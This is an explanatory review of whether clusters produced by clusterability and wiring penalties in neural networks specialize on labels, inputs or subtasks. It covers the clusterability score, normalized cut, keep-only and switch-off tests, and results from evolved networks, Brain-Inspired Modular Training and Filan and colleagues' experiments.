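# Whether clusters produced by clusterability penalties specialize on particular inputs, labels or subtasks

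## What a clusterability penalty asks for and what it leaves open

An artificial neural network is a program made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the signals from the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes on the sum (in the most common design, only if it is positive). During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. Ordinary training doesn't limit which neurons may work together, and in a fully connected layer every neuron is connected by a weight to every neuron in the next layer.

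A clusterability penalty is an extra term in the loss that rewards connection weight within clusters and discourages it between them. A cluster is a group of neurons that the researcher treats as one unit. The penalty comes from interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks reach their answers. They hope that a network made of separable pieces is easier to understand one piece at a time.

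An analyst can study a cluster alone, or delete it to remove one ability, only if the cluster performs a distinct function. If the clusters hold arbitrary fragments of one shared computation, the network is no easier to analyze or edit, even though it divides cleanly into clusters.

### The weight graph and the clusterability score

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) defines clusters by representing a network as a graph, called the weight graph. Each neuron is a node, and each edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers, with a strength equal to the absolute value of the weight between them. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, each node is the whole output of one filter. The paper uses an algorithm to search for clusters and grades the result by its normalized cut, which is low when little of each cluster's connection weight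 leaves the cluster.

One can also fix the clusters first and train the weights to fit them. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, take a single weight matrix, cut its input neurons and its output neurons into k groups of equal size, and pair each input group with one output group. The cut is arbitrary: neighbouring neurons go together because that makes the pictures tidier. They tried a cleverer starting division, based on which weights change together during training, and its small advantage disappeared once the penalty had done its work. Their clusterability score is

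$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j} s_{ij}\,W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight from input neuron i to output neuron j, and $s_{ij}$ is 1 if both neurons belong to the same cluster and 0 if they do not. C is thus the share of the layer's total squared weight that lies inside clusters.

Take a layer with four inputs, four outputs and two clusters. Cluster A holds the first two inputs and outputs, and cluster B holds the other two:

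$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 2 & -2 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 & 2 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The upper left block belongs to A, and its squares add up to 9 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 18. The lower right block belongs to B and also gives 18. The other two blocks hold four weights of size 1, which cross between the clusters and contribute 4. So C = 36/40 = 0.9. If the four crossing weights were zero, C would be 1. Because the weights are squared, one large crossing weight lowers C more than several small ones with the same total size. Replacing the four crossing weights with a single weight of 4 would lower C to 36/52, or about 0.69.

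A layer with no structure scores about 1/k, since k of the k² blocks lie inside clusters. Real layers start near that value. Golechha and colleagues report 0.24 for Pythia-70m, a small language model, with four clusters, where 1/k is 0.25. After two passes of further training with the penalty, the score was 0.97.

The penalized loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \lambda C$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss and λ sets how much clustering is worth relative to correct answers. (The paper prints the λ term with a minus sign in one section and a plus sign in another; only a term that lowers the loss as C rises can reward clustering.) Golechha and colleagues mostly use four clusters and say that their results hold across various values of λ.

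### Three things a cluster could specialize on

"Specialized" can mean at least three things here, and a cluster may qualify in one sense and fail in another.

A cluster could specialize on output labels. In a network that sorts photographs into ten classes, one cluster might matter for "ship" and "airplane" but hardly at all for "frog". Labels are the easiest case to test because every test image comes with one. An experimenter can compare accuracy class by class, or calculate how much information the most active cluster's identity gives about the class, as Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) do in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*.

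A cluster could instead specialize on kinds of input that cut across the labels, such as images with a blue background, or chemistry questions about oxidation states rather than reaction speed. This sense of specialization is often more natural for language models, since the "label" is just the next word.

A cluster could also specialize on a subtask, an intermediate computation that the rest of the network uses. For example, a cluster that detects wheels would help the network recognize both cars and trucks, so it would not be specific to either label. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) use this sense in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, where they define a network as locally specialized to the extent that parts of it perform some "comprehensible sub-task". In networks trained without a clusterability penalty, they found groups of neurons that responded together to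 features of the input, but almost none that were tied to a class label. So clusters that don't specialize on labels may still specialize on inputs or subtasks.

### Keep-only tests, switch-off tests and control networks

Studies in this literature mostly use two interventions. In a keep-only test, the experimenter sets the activity of every cluster but one to zero, runs the network, and records what it still gets right. In a switch-off test, the experimenter sets only one cluster's activity to zero and leaves the others running. Golechha and colleagues call these ON- and OFF-interventions. A cluster is sufficient for trucks if it still recognizes them alone, and necessary if the network stops recognizing them without it.

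Neither property implies the other. A cluster can be sufficient for a label but unnecessary if another cluster in the layer does the same job, and a cluster that performs one essential step can be necessary without being sufficient for any label. Neither property establishes specialization either. A cluster that handles every label on its own is sufficient for each but specialized on none, so a keep-only test must also record what the cluster fails at. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) includes such a test on selected weights rather than clusters. Masking the other weights in the tested matrices preserved much of the network's performance on the target task but reduced its performance on other tasks.

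A failed keep-only test is weaker evidence against specialization than it looks, because a cluster might have a distinct function and still produce nonsense without the neurons it normally works with. Rossigneux and Haroun point out that when all clusters stay active throughout training, every example can use all of them, and nothing forces any one cluster to work alone.

The strictest standard is double dissociation, which comes from neuroscience. Damage to one region must impair one function and spare another, and damage to a second region must do the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, use this test to decide whether two computations in a network are separate. It rules out the possibility that one function is just more easily impaired by any damage.

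All of these tests need a comparison, because almost any block of neurons will matter more for some labels than for others. For example, Rossigneux and Haroun trained an ordinary image classifier on 100 classes without any penalty, divided a layer into four blocks, and assigned each class to the block that was most often the most active on it. When they switched off a block, accuracy fell by 32 percentage points on the classes assigned to it and by 22 points on the rest.

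The right comparison depends on the claim. Hod and colleagues, like the earlier *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), compare each group of neurons with random groups of the same size from the same layer. This tests whether the division has picked out unusual groups within a given network, and matching the sizes accounts for the greater damage done by deleting more neurons. Testing whether a penalty made the groups unusual requires a control network with the same design, data and training but no penalty, divided into clusters of the same size and put through the same tests. The specialization due to the penalty is the amount by which specialization in the penalized network exceeds that in the control network.

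### Why the penalty does not decide the matter

The formula for C uses only the weights and the assignment of neurons to clusters, not images, labels or neuron activity. The same is true of the normalized cut. Filan and colleagues state that their definition refers "only to the learned weights of the network".

The derivative makes this concrete. Write T for the layer's total squared weight. Then

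$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{2\,W_{ij}\,(s_{ij} - C)}{T}$$

For a weight inside a cluster, the bracket is 1 − C, which is positive as long as any weight crosses, so the penalty increases the weight's magnitude. For a crossing weight, the bracket is −C, so the penalty shrinks the weight towards zero. The strength of the push depends on the weight's value, C and T. A weight that helps recognize ships gets the same push as an equally large weight in the same kind of block that helps recognize frogs or does nothing useful.

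Altering the weights can also ruin the network without affecting C. Flipping the sign of any weight in the matrix above, or shuffling the weights within cluster A's block, leaves C at 0.9 but changes what the layer computes.

The full loss does contain labels, through the task term. Training with the penalty might therefore favour specialization indirectly, if giving each cluster its own job is the easiest way to get the answers right with few connections between clusters. Filan and colleagues started from a related guess, that clusters arise in ordinary networks because different parts independently compute different things. That guess explains separate weights by separate jobs. A penalty produces separate weights directly, and inferring separate jobs from them requires its own argument or experiment. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* said in 2020 that the functional significance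 of weight clusters remained to be shown. Rossigneux and Haroun make the same point about partitions in general, that dividing a layer fixes where the parts are without giving them a role.

The layers around the clustered one matter just as much. In the image classifier of Golechha and colleagues, the penalty applies to one matrix, fc2, which connects 64 neurons to 64 others and holds 4,096 of the network's 271,424 parameters, or about 1.5 percent. (They report 1,024 connections between clusters. By the layer sizes they list, 1,024 is the number inside the four clusters, and 3,072 cross between them. Either number is a tiny share of the network's parameters.) The layer before, fc1, can send any mixture of image features to any cluster, and the output layer scores each label by adding up contributions from all the clusters. So a perfect C guarantees that the clusters do not exchange signals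 within fc2, but it does not restrict what they receive or how later layers combine their results.

Unpenalized layers can even mix separate functions across clusters, so that the functions are modular but the clusters are not specialized. Suppose a network computes two independent signals, u and v. An earlier layer sends u + v to cluster A and u − v to cluster B, and a later layer recovers u from the sum of the clusters' signals and v from their difference. (If neurons pass on only positive values, a signal that can go negative needs a pair of neurons, but the example still holds.) The clusters never interact, so C can be 1, yet switching off either cluster damages both functions. Saha and colleagues describe the general case, in which a rotation of a layer's activity can spread two independent computations over every neuron while keeping them fully separable along directions that no single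 neuron matches.

### Three networks with the same score

A small example with four equally common classes shows how little C constrains. The clustered layer has eight neurons, four in cluster A and four in cluster B. The clustered matrix is the identity, so each neuron passes on what it receives, no weight connects the two clusters, and C = 1. In each cluster, the four neurons hold the scores for classes 1 to 4, one class per neuron. The output layer adds A's scores to B's class by class, and the network picks the class with the highest total, breaking ties at random. The three networks in this example share this design and differ only in what the earlier, unpenalized layers send to the clustered layer.

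In the split network, A handles classes 1 and 2, and B handles classes 3 and 4. For an image of class 1, A contributes the scores (1, 0, 0, 0) and B contributes nothing.

In the duplicate network, both clusters carry the same evidence for every class. An image of class 1 gives (1, 0, 0, 0) in both A and B.

In the two-bit network, each cluster encodes one bit of the class. Cluster A encodes whether the class is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and cluster B encodes whether it is odd or even. For an image of class 1, A contributes class scores of (1, 1, 0, 0) and B contributes (1, 0, 1, 0). These sum to (2, 1, 1, 0), so the network predicts class 1.

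With both clusters running, all three networks are right every time. The table gives their accuracy after each of the two tests on cluster A.

| Network | A off: classes 1 and 2 | A off: classes 3 and 4 | Only A on: classes 1 and 2 | Only A on: classes 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 25% | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Duplicate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two-bit | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

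Without A, the split network's accuracy on classes 1 and 2 falls to 25%, the chance level for four classes, while its accuracy on the other two is unchanged. Switching off B does the reverse, so this is a double dissociation between labels. The duplicate network loses no accuracy. Without A, the two-bit network's accuracy falls to 50% on every class, because B alone only narrows the answer to two classes.

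Summary measures can hide the differences between these cases. Hod and colleagues use the overall drop in accuracy when a group of neurons is turned off, and the gap between the most and least affected classes. With A off, the overall drop is 37.5 points in the split network, 0 in the duplicate network and 50 in the two-bit network, so the network with the largest drop has no label specialization. The gap between classes is 75 points in the split network and 0 in both of the others, so it can't distinguish the duplicate network, where A is redundant, from the two-bit network, where A is indispensable.

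Ordinary training may produce something like the duplicate network. Dropout, a common training method that silences random neurons at each step, favours networks that can do without any particular neuron. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) found that dropout made the groups among a network's hidden neurons much more distinct, although they had expected the opposite. They attribute this to dropout making the neurons more redundant, and add that it may explain why Filan and colleagues found more clusterable weights in networks trained with dropout. If so, a high clusterability score can sometimes be a sign of duplication.

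The two-bit network is harder to classify, because cluster A does not specialize in any label but may specialize perfectly in a subtask. A cannot identify any class alone, and identifying each class depends on it equally. With A switched off, the network can still tell odd classes from even ones but can only guess between the pair {1, 2} and the pair {3, 4}. Switching off B has the reverse effect. This is again a double dissociation, this time between two bits, and an experimenter who tested only labels would miss it. Whether it counts as specialization depends on what the classes are. If classes 1 and 2 are ships and trucks, and classes 3 and 4 are cats and dogs, then A separates vehicles from animals, which is an easily understood subtask. If the numbering instead pairs ships with cats and trucks with dogs, every figure in the table stays the same, but A no longer separates groups that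 have names.

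## Penalties on wiring from 2013 to 2023 and tasks that come in separate parts

The idea that sparsely connected groups of neurons will take on separate tasks came from biology. Connections between nerve cells use material and energy, and long ones delay signals. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) credits the neuroscientist Santiago Ramón y Cajal with suggesting in 1899 that pressure to reduce wiring could divide a nervous system into parts as a side effect. Jacobs and Jordan (1992) found that a bias towards short connections made a simulated network more modular, meaning that it divided more clearly into densely connected groups with few links between them, but Bullinaria (2001) could not reproduce this with other learning algorithms.

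### The retina task

Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, used a task whose parts were known in advance. The input is a simple retina of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Each half can show 16 patterns, 8 of which count as an "object". The network must output whether both halves contain an object. The obvious design has one detector for each half, which needs only that half's pixels, and a final step that combines the two results.

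Kashtan and Alon bred their networks by simulated evolution, in which a program scores a population of networks, copies the better ones with random mutations and repeats this for thousands of generations. With a fixed goal, the networks learned the task but did not divide into a left part and a right part. Kashtan and Alon then changed the goal every so often while keeping its subproblems the same, for example from "left and right" to "left or right". They called these modularly varying goals. With these goals, the networks evolved separate parts and adapted faster to each change, presumably because a network that already detects left and right separately only has to relearn how to combine the two results.

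Clune and colleagues point out that this may not explain modularity in nature, because nobody knows how many natural environments change this way, or whether they change fast enough.

### Connection costs in evolved networks

Clune and colleagues kept the goal fixed and penalized wiring. They ran 50 trials in which evolution selected only for correct answers and 50 in which it also selected for short connections. Each trial had a population of 1,000 networks and lasted 25,000 generations. The penalty was the summed squared length of all connections, with the hidden neurons placed to minimize that sum. To give accuracy priority, the program applied the penalty only 25 percent of the time.

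Clune and colleagues measured structure with a standard score called Q. An algorithm looks for the division of the network that keeps the most connections inside groups, and Q measures how far the number of those internal connections exceeds the number expected in a random network with equally many connections. The median Q was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. Networks with the cost also performed better, with a median accuracy of 1.0, compared with 0.98 (about five wrong answers out of 256) without it. They needed 110 trials to collect 50 perfect networks with the cost and 320 without it.

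Q measures only wiring, so Clune and colleagues also tested in two ways whether the parts matched the task. First, they split each network in two at the division that maximized Q and checked whether the left and right pixels landed on different sides. They did in 56 percent of the trials with a connection cost and in none of the trials without it. Assigning each pixel to a side by coin toss would produce the correct split less than 1 percent of the time. Second, they looked for a pair of neurons in which one always gave the correct answer for the left half and the other always did so for the right. They found such a pair in 39 percent of the trials with the cost and in none without it.

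The second measure is better evidence of separate jobs because it depends on what the neurons compute. But neither measure is a switch-off test, and both have many exceptions. In 44 percent of the trials with a connection cost, the best two-way division of the wiring did not match the halves of the retina, even though the task is very easy to divide.

The layout of the task was not the source of the high Q. The left pixels sit next to each other, so a penalty on connection length favours wiring them together whatever the task is. Clune and colleagues therefore ran further trials with the pixel positions scrambled. Median Q was 0.35, and neither Q nor performance differed significantly from the original layout. A penalty on the number of connections, which ignores length, also raised both Q and performance. However, Q does not measure whether the groups still followed the two halves.

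Clune and colleagues also tested whether the evolved structure was useful. They took networks that performed perfectly, changed the goal from "left and right" to "left or right", and let them evolve again. Networks with a connection cost needed a median of 3 generations to become perfect at the new goal, compared with 65 for the others. When the goal changed from "or" to "and", the medians were 12 and 222.5. One would expect this if the detectors survived and only the last step had to change. But the networks evolved with the cost also had fewer neurons and connections, so there was less to adjust, which alone could explain some of the gap.

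Other tasks with built-in parts gave similar results. On a task made of five separate "exclusive or" problems, in which the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on, the connection cost produced a separate group for each problem in nearly every trial. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, extended this to tasks whose subproblems are nested inside larger ones. Networks evolved with a connection cost became modular and hierarchical, while those evolved without one did not become hierarchical. The cost improves performance less reliably. *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks* (2017) found no difference in performance between networks evolved with and without the cost, perhaps because those without it already did well enough.

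### Brain-Inspired Modular Training

Simulated evolution works for networks of a couple of dozen neurons, but modern networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how the loss would change with each weight and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) added the connection cost to this kind of training and called the method Brain-Inspired Modular Training. They wanted interpretable networks, whose parts a person could see in a drawing of the weights.

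The method gives every neuron a position. In the simplest version, each layer is a horizontal row, and successive rows lie a fixed distance apart. A connection between a neuron at horizontal position x and a neuron in the next row at x′ has length

$$d = A\,|x - x'| + y_*$$

where $y_*$ is the spacing between rows and A sets how much sideways distance counts. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum d\,|w|$$

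with the sum running over every weight w in the network. (A similar term covers the biases, the constants that neurons add to their inputs.) A connection is therefore expensive if it is strong, long or both. If A is 0, all connections cost the same per unit of weight, and the formula reduces to the L1 penalty, an old and common method for making networks sparse.

Gradient descent has trouble minimizing this loss. Suppose a neuron at the far left of its row connects mostly to neurons at the far right. Moving it to the right would lower the penalty, but gradient descent changes weights in small steps, and no series of small steps can move the neuron there without first making the network worse. Liu and colleagues therefore let neurons swap positions. Every 200 training steps, the program ranks the neurons in a layer by the total size of their incoming and outgoing weights. It takes the top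 few, tries swapping each of them with the other neurons in the row, and makes the swap that reduces the wiring most. Each neuron keeps its weights when it moves, so the network computes exactly the same function as before.

### From wiring length to a cut penalty

The cost in Brain-Inspired Modular Training is closely related to the penalties on clusters. Divide the neurons into groups, and replace physical distance with a simpler one that is 0 between neurons in the same group and 1 between neurons in different groups. All the terms for weights inside groups vanish, leaving

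$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{between groups}} |w|$$

The sum is the total strength of the edges between groups in the weight graph. Graph theorists call this the cut, and the normalized cut divides it by each group's total connection weight. So a penalty on the cut is a wiring penalty in which only the distance between groups counts. The swaps also have a counterpart, since exchanging two neurons from different groups reassigns each to the other's group.

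The cut differs from the clusterability score C in how it treats large weights. In the earlier four-by-four example, merging the four crossing weights into a single weight of 4 lowers C but leaves the cut at 4. During training, the penalty on absolute weights pushes every crossing weight towards zero with the same force λ, however small the weight is, and so tends to eliminate it, while the push from C fades as the weight shrinks.

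A more important difference is that physical distance has no group boundaries. For example, suppose a layer has 64 input neurons and 64 output neurons in two parallel rows, and each output neuron is connected with equal weights to the input neuron directly opposite and to that neuron's immediate neighbours. This makes 190 connections, all of them short. If each row is divided into four groups of 16, only 6 connections cross between groups, so C is 184/190, or about 0.97, the same score that Golechha and colleagues reached in a language model by training for it. But the boundaries are arbitrary, because exactly 6 connections would still cross if all three were moved five places to the left. Short wiring is therefore enough for a high clusterability score, even if the network has no distinct parts.

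### Which tasks split into visible parts

Liu and colleagues got their clearest results from mathematical formulas. In one experiment, a network received four numbers and had to compute two outputs:

$$y_1 = x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4), \qquad y_2 = (x_1 + x_3)^3$$

The first output depends only on $x_2$ and $x_4$, and the second only on $x_1$ and $x_3$. After training, the network consisted of two parallel parts, one for each output, with no visible connection between them. Here the wiring determines what each part does, because a group of neurons that receives only $x_1$ and $x_3$ and sends signals only to $y_2$ cannot contribute to anything else. This works because the penalty covers every layer from the inputs to the outputs. Penalizing a single matrix in the middle would not guarantee it.

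Other formulas share intermediate results. The outputs $x_1^2$, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2$ can be produced by computing each square once and reusing it. The trained network had exactly three active neurons in its second hidden layer, one for each square. When the task was to compute the distance $\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2+(x_3-x_4)^2}$, a single neuron in the third hidden layer remained active, and its activity closely tracked the quantity under the root. These neurons correspond to subtasks, which Liu and colleagues could confirm because the formulas specify the intermediate results. The sparse networks' error was about a quarter higher on the task with two independent outputs and about ten times as high on the distance task, although it was tiny in both cases.

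A network trained to add two numbers modulo 59, which means discarding multiples of 59, developed wiring with three parallel trees. It was right every time with all three, but removing one reduced accuracy to 15, 29 or 34 percent, depending on the tree. Liu and colleagues compare the trees to voters whose majority corrects individual errors. The results fit this comparison poorly, because a majority vote among reliable voters should usually survive the loss of one. It seems more likely that each tree supplies part of the evidence for most answers. The network needs all three trees under either explanation, but the overall accuracies do not show whether removing different trees causes errors on different sums.

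The details of the wiring also depended on chance. In the addition task, Liu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights. The trees mostly stayed in place, but the connections from the second layer to the output changed considerably. Other random starting weights produced different numbers of trees, usually an odd number.

The method produced less interpretable structure on images. Liu and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and accuracy fell only from 98.5 to 98.0 percent. The network became sparse and stopped using the pixels at the edges, which are always blank. The output neurons for 1 and 7 became neighbours, probably because the digits look alike. In the first layer, 38 features had large weights, and they looked more complex than edge detectors. But the drawing of the network did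 not separate into identifiable parts, such as a group for loops or for the digit 4. A reviewer of the journal version said that interpretation was already harder for this network, the largest in the paper.

The reviewers also asked for a definition and a measurement of modularity. In the revision, Liu and colleagues computed a Q-type score over five random starts per task, and their method scored higher on every task than ordinary training or an L1 penalty. They conceded in their reply that the method encourages sparsity and modularity together, so they could not tell which of the two caused the loss of performance. The drawings are hard to interpret for the same reason, because a network with few connections is easier to read whether or not it has separate parts.

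Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched the digit network for neurons that perform a specific subtask, detecting closed circles. He fed the network an 8 and then a 3, which looks like an 8 with its loops open. He copied the activity of single neurons from the first run into the second, and kept the neurons that moved the output most towards the output for the 8. He did the same with a 6 and a 5. The search found smaller and better circuits in less time in networks trained with the full method than in networks trained with only some or none of its ingredients. But Nainani chose circles himself, and the procedure always returns the top-ranked neurons in each layer, so it would have returned a "circle circuit" from any network. A neuron that merely responds to the left edge of an 8 would also qualify.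 The experiment shows that the method makes such searches easier, but it doesn't establish that a separate group of neurons detects circles.

### Growing Brains

In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) later applied the method to a recurrent network, in which the hidden neurons feed their activity back to one another at every time step. They trained it on 20 simple cognitive tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. The tasks fall into families that share subtasks. Earlier work had found that recurrent networks trained on such tasks develop functional clusters, groups of neurons that are active in the same subtasks, even without a penalty on wiring. However, these clusters did not match the physical arrangement of the neurons.

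The network had 400 hidden neurons on a 20-by-20 grid, and training penalized long connections between them more heavily than short ones. After training, only about 100 neurons, mostly near the middle of the grid, remained important. The researchers calculated how much each neuron's activity varied during each of the 20 tasks. They then grouped neurons with similar profiles into functional clusters and checked whether the members of a cluster were close together on the grid.

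The researchers measured the share of isolated neurons, those with no member of their own cluster among their eight neighbours, and the average size of the clusters on the grid. Both should be small if neurons with the same function are neighbours. To find out how small they would be by chance, the researchers shuffled the positions of the important neurons 10,000 times. The network trained with the wiring cost scored significantly below the shuffled versions on both measures, while networks trained with a plain L1 penalty or no penalty scored within the random range. The same held when they arranged the neurons in a line, and again on a harder set of 84 tasks. They added the harder set because a network can solve the original 20 tasks even if each hidden neuron is connected only to itself, so the wiring between neurons hardly matters for those tasks.

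The shuffles are good evidence that the arrangement didn't arise by chance. The comparison with the other two networks is much weaker than it looks. Without a distance penalty, a neuron's position has no effect on training, so positions in those networks are random and the networks were almost certain to score within the random range. *Growing Brains* lacks a fairer control, which would take the network with the L1 penalty, swap its neurons' positions until the wiring was as short as possible, and then measure the clusters. If they were as compact as the clusters in the network trained with the distance penalty, the penalty would have added nothing beyond what rearranging neurons can achieve.

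The researchers also defined the clusters by function and then looked at where they were, which is the reverse of defining clusters by wiring, as a clusterability penalty does, and testing what they do. They did not switch off any cluster to see which tasks suffered. The functional clusters appear even without the wiring penalty, so the most natural reading is that the tasks produced the specialization and the penalty gathered each group into one place.

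### Tasks with known parts and tasks without them

In nearly all of these successes, the experimenters knew the parts of the task before training. The retina has two halves, the formulas have independent terms, and the cognitive tasks are assembled from shared subtasks. The experimenters could therefore check whether the groups in the network matched those parts, and in 44 percent of the retina trials the groups did not. These tasks were also unusually favourable to specialization. When two outputs share no inputs, a network loses nothing by computing them separately, and a wiring penalty removes the connections it can do without. Digit recognition does not divide this way, because most pixels matter for most digits.

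In the retina experiments, Clune and colleagues also tested a task with no separate parts. They evolved networks to answer whether any four of the eight pixels were on, which requires information from the whole retina. The connection cost raised Q on this task too, though not as far as on the divided retina. Among randomly generated networks that had not evolved for any task, those with lower connection costs also tended to be more modular. Much of the modularity therefore comes from reducing connection costs alone, so a high Q on a task whose parts are unknown is not evidence that the network's modules correspond to parts of the task.

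Better performance does not show that clusters have specialized either. Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen (2019), in *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives*, built a version of the retina task without separate parts by choosing 64 of the 256 possible images at random and making the network accept only those. Rewarding evolution for trying many different ways of dividing the network improved performance even on these random images, where there was no correct division to discover. Rewarding a single division that they had chosen themselves helped on the ordinary retina task, where the correct division is obvious, but did not do as well on controlling a walking robot, where it isn't. They write that with methods that rely on connection costs, it is "not always obvious which module solves which subproblem".

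*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* applies the argument from biology to ordinary trained networks. It cites the pressure on living things to minimize connections as its reason for pruning the networks (deleting their weakest weights) before searching them for clusters. The clusters were often clearer than those in randomly shuffled versions of the same networks, but the paper describes the networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

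## The first cut penalties and the first tests of what clusters do, 2020 to 2022

Between 2020 and 2022, two overlapping teams centred on the University of California, Berkeley studied clustering in networks. Filan and colleagues designed a penalty on the cut and measured how far it divided a network. The second team then designed tests of what clusters do, but ran them only on networks trained without a penalty.

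### The normalized cut

The cut alone is a poor guide to where a network divides, because the cheapest cut often just slices off one weakly connected neuron. The normalized cut corrects for this:

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the edges that leave cluster $X_i$. The volume, $\text{vol}(X_i)$, is the sum of the strengths of all edges attached to the cluster's neurons. An edge inside the cluster counts twice, once for the neuron at each end.

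In the earlier four-by-four matrix, the absolute weights inside cluster A add up to 3 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 8, and those between A and B add up to 4. A's volume is 2 × 8 + 4 = 20, so its term is 4/20 = 0.2. B's term is the same, so the normalized cut is 0.4. A cluster of one neuron whose edges total 1 would add only 1 to the plain cut, but its term in the normalized cut would be 1/1 = 1, the maximum.

Dividing the normalized cut by k gives the average share of a cluster's connection weight that leaves the cluster, which is 20 percent in this example. Filan and colleagues used 12 clusters. If connection weight were spread evenly, about eleven twelfths of each cluster's weight would leave it, and the normalized cut would be about 11. Their untrained networks had values between 10.2 and 10.4, because an algorithm that searches for the best division will find one that cuts slightly less weight, even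 when the weights are random.

The algorithm, spectral clustering, uses the weight graph to give each neuron a position so that strongly connected neurons are near each other, then groups neighbours. It can still go wrong when a few small groups of neurons become almost disconnected while most of the network stays in one piece. This happened in some networks trained with an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights by adding their squares to the loss, and it brought their normalized cut close to zero. Filan and colleagues discarded those networks and trained new ones.

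### Clusters in ordinary networks

A low normalized cut can come from the sizes of the weights alone. If a layer has a few large weights and many tiny ones, some way of dividing the network will avoid cutting most of the large ones. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered each shuffled copy. If a network has a lower normalized cut than its shuffled copies, some of its clusterability comes from how its weights are arranged.

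The networks were fully connected, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and were trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in the same format. On MNIST, the average normalized cut after ordinary training was 10.02, compared with 10.17 for shuffled copies of the networks. After 90 percent of the weights were pruned, it was 8.88, compared with 9.18 for shuffled copies. With both dropout and pruning, it was 8.35, compared with 9.25. In all five runs of each kind, the trained network scored below all 50 of its shuffled copies.

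These differences are reliable, but they don't mean that the network is made of separate pieces. Even at 8.35, about 70 percent of an average cluster's connection weight links it to other clusters.

Convolutional networks gave mixed results. After pruning, none of the small ones trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST scored below all its shuffled copies. A larger design trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, did so reliably only with both dropout and pruning. Filan and colleagues also examined six published networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. All six scored below at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies, but the margin was sometimes very small, as with ResNet-50, which scored 4.125 while its copies averaged 4.185.

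### Random images with random labels

To test whether the training algorithm produces clusters regardless of what the network learns, Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of pure noise, each with a random label from 0 to 9. The networks stayed at chance accuracy, about 10 percent. Their normalized cut before pruning was about 10.3, the same as in untrained networks. After pruning it was 9.34, compared with 9.33 for the shuffled copies. Training for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 20 made no difference.

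Filan and colleagues then reduced the set to 3,000 noise images, few enough for the networks to memorize. Without dropout, all ten networks learned every label, and all ten scored below all their shuffled copies, with an average of 8.75 against 9.15. With dropout, most failed to memorize the images, and only six of the ten scored below their copies. They conclude that clusterability develops along with learning or memorization, and that running the training algorithm isn't enough to produce it.

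The memorization result also weakens the case for reading clusters as meaningful parts. Networks that memorized noise images with random labels were about as clusterable as networks that learned to classify digits, even though the noise images contain no edges, shapes or categories that could give a cluster a comprehensible subtask. Each cluster might still have stored its own share of the images, but no one tested whether clusters did this.

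### Tasks built for parallel computation

If clusters arise because different parts of a network compute different things, tasks that reward parallel computation should produce more of them. Filan and colleagues built several such tasks.

Each input in the "halves" datasets is two images squeezed side by side into one. In the "same" version, both images belong to one class, and the network must name it. In the "diff" version, the two classes are independent, and the answer is the last digit of their sum. As in the retina task, a network could handle each half separately and then combine the results. On digits, after pruning, the "diff" networks had a normalized cut of 8.46 (lower means more clusterable), compared with 9.18 for their shuffled copies. The "same" networks had 8.92, and their copies 9.04. On clothing, however, the "diff" networks had a higher normalized cut than the "same" networks,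 8.64 compared with 8.45, and were slightly more clusterable only when each was compared with its shuffled copies.

Convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position, so side-by-side images don't suit them. Filan and colleagues instead made "stack" datasets, which put the two images in separate input channels, like the red, green and blue channels of a colour photograph. The "same" and "diff" rules stayed as before. The normalized cut was lower for "diff" than for "same" in every comparison, but only by 1 to 4 percent. Before pruning, 4 of the 10 "diff" networks scored below all their shuffled copies, and after pruning none did. None of the "same" networks did at either stage. So the structure of the task raised clusterability only a little, even though the two images arrived through separate channels and were unrelated until the final sum.

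A task with shared intermediate results had a clearer effect. A fully connected network received two numbers, x and y, and had to output the values of 512 polynomials, all sums of the same few products, such as $x^2y$. After pruning, the normalized cut was 8.01, compared with 9.30 for the shuffled copies. Filan and colleagues did not examine whether any cluster computed a particular product.

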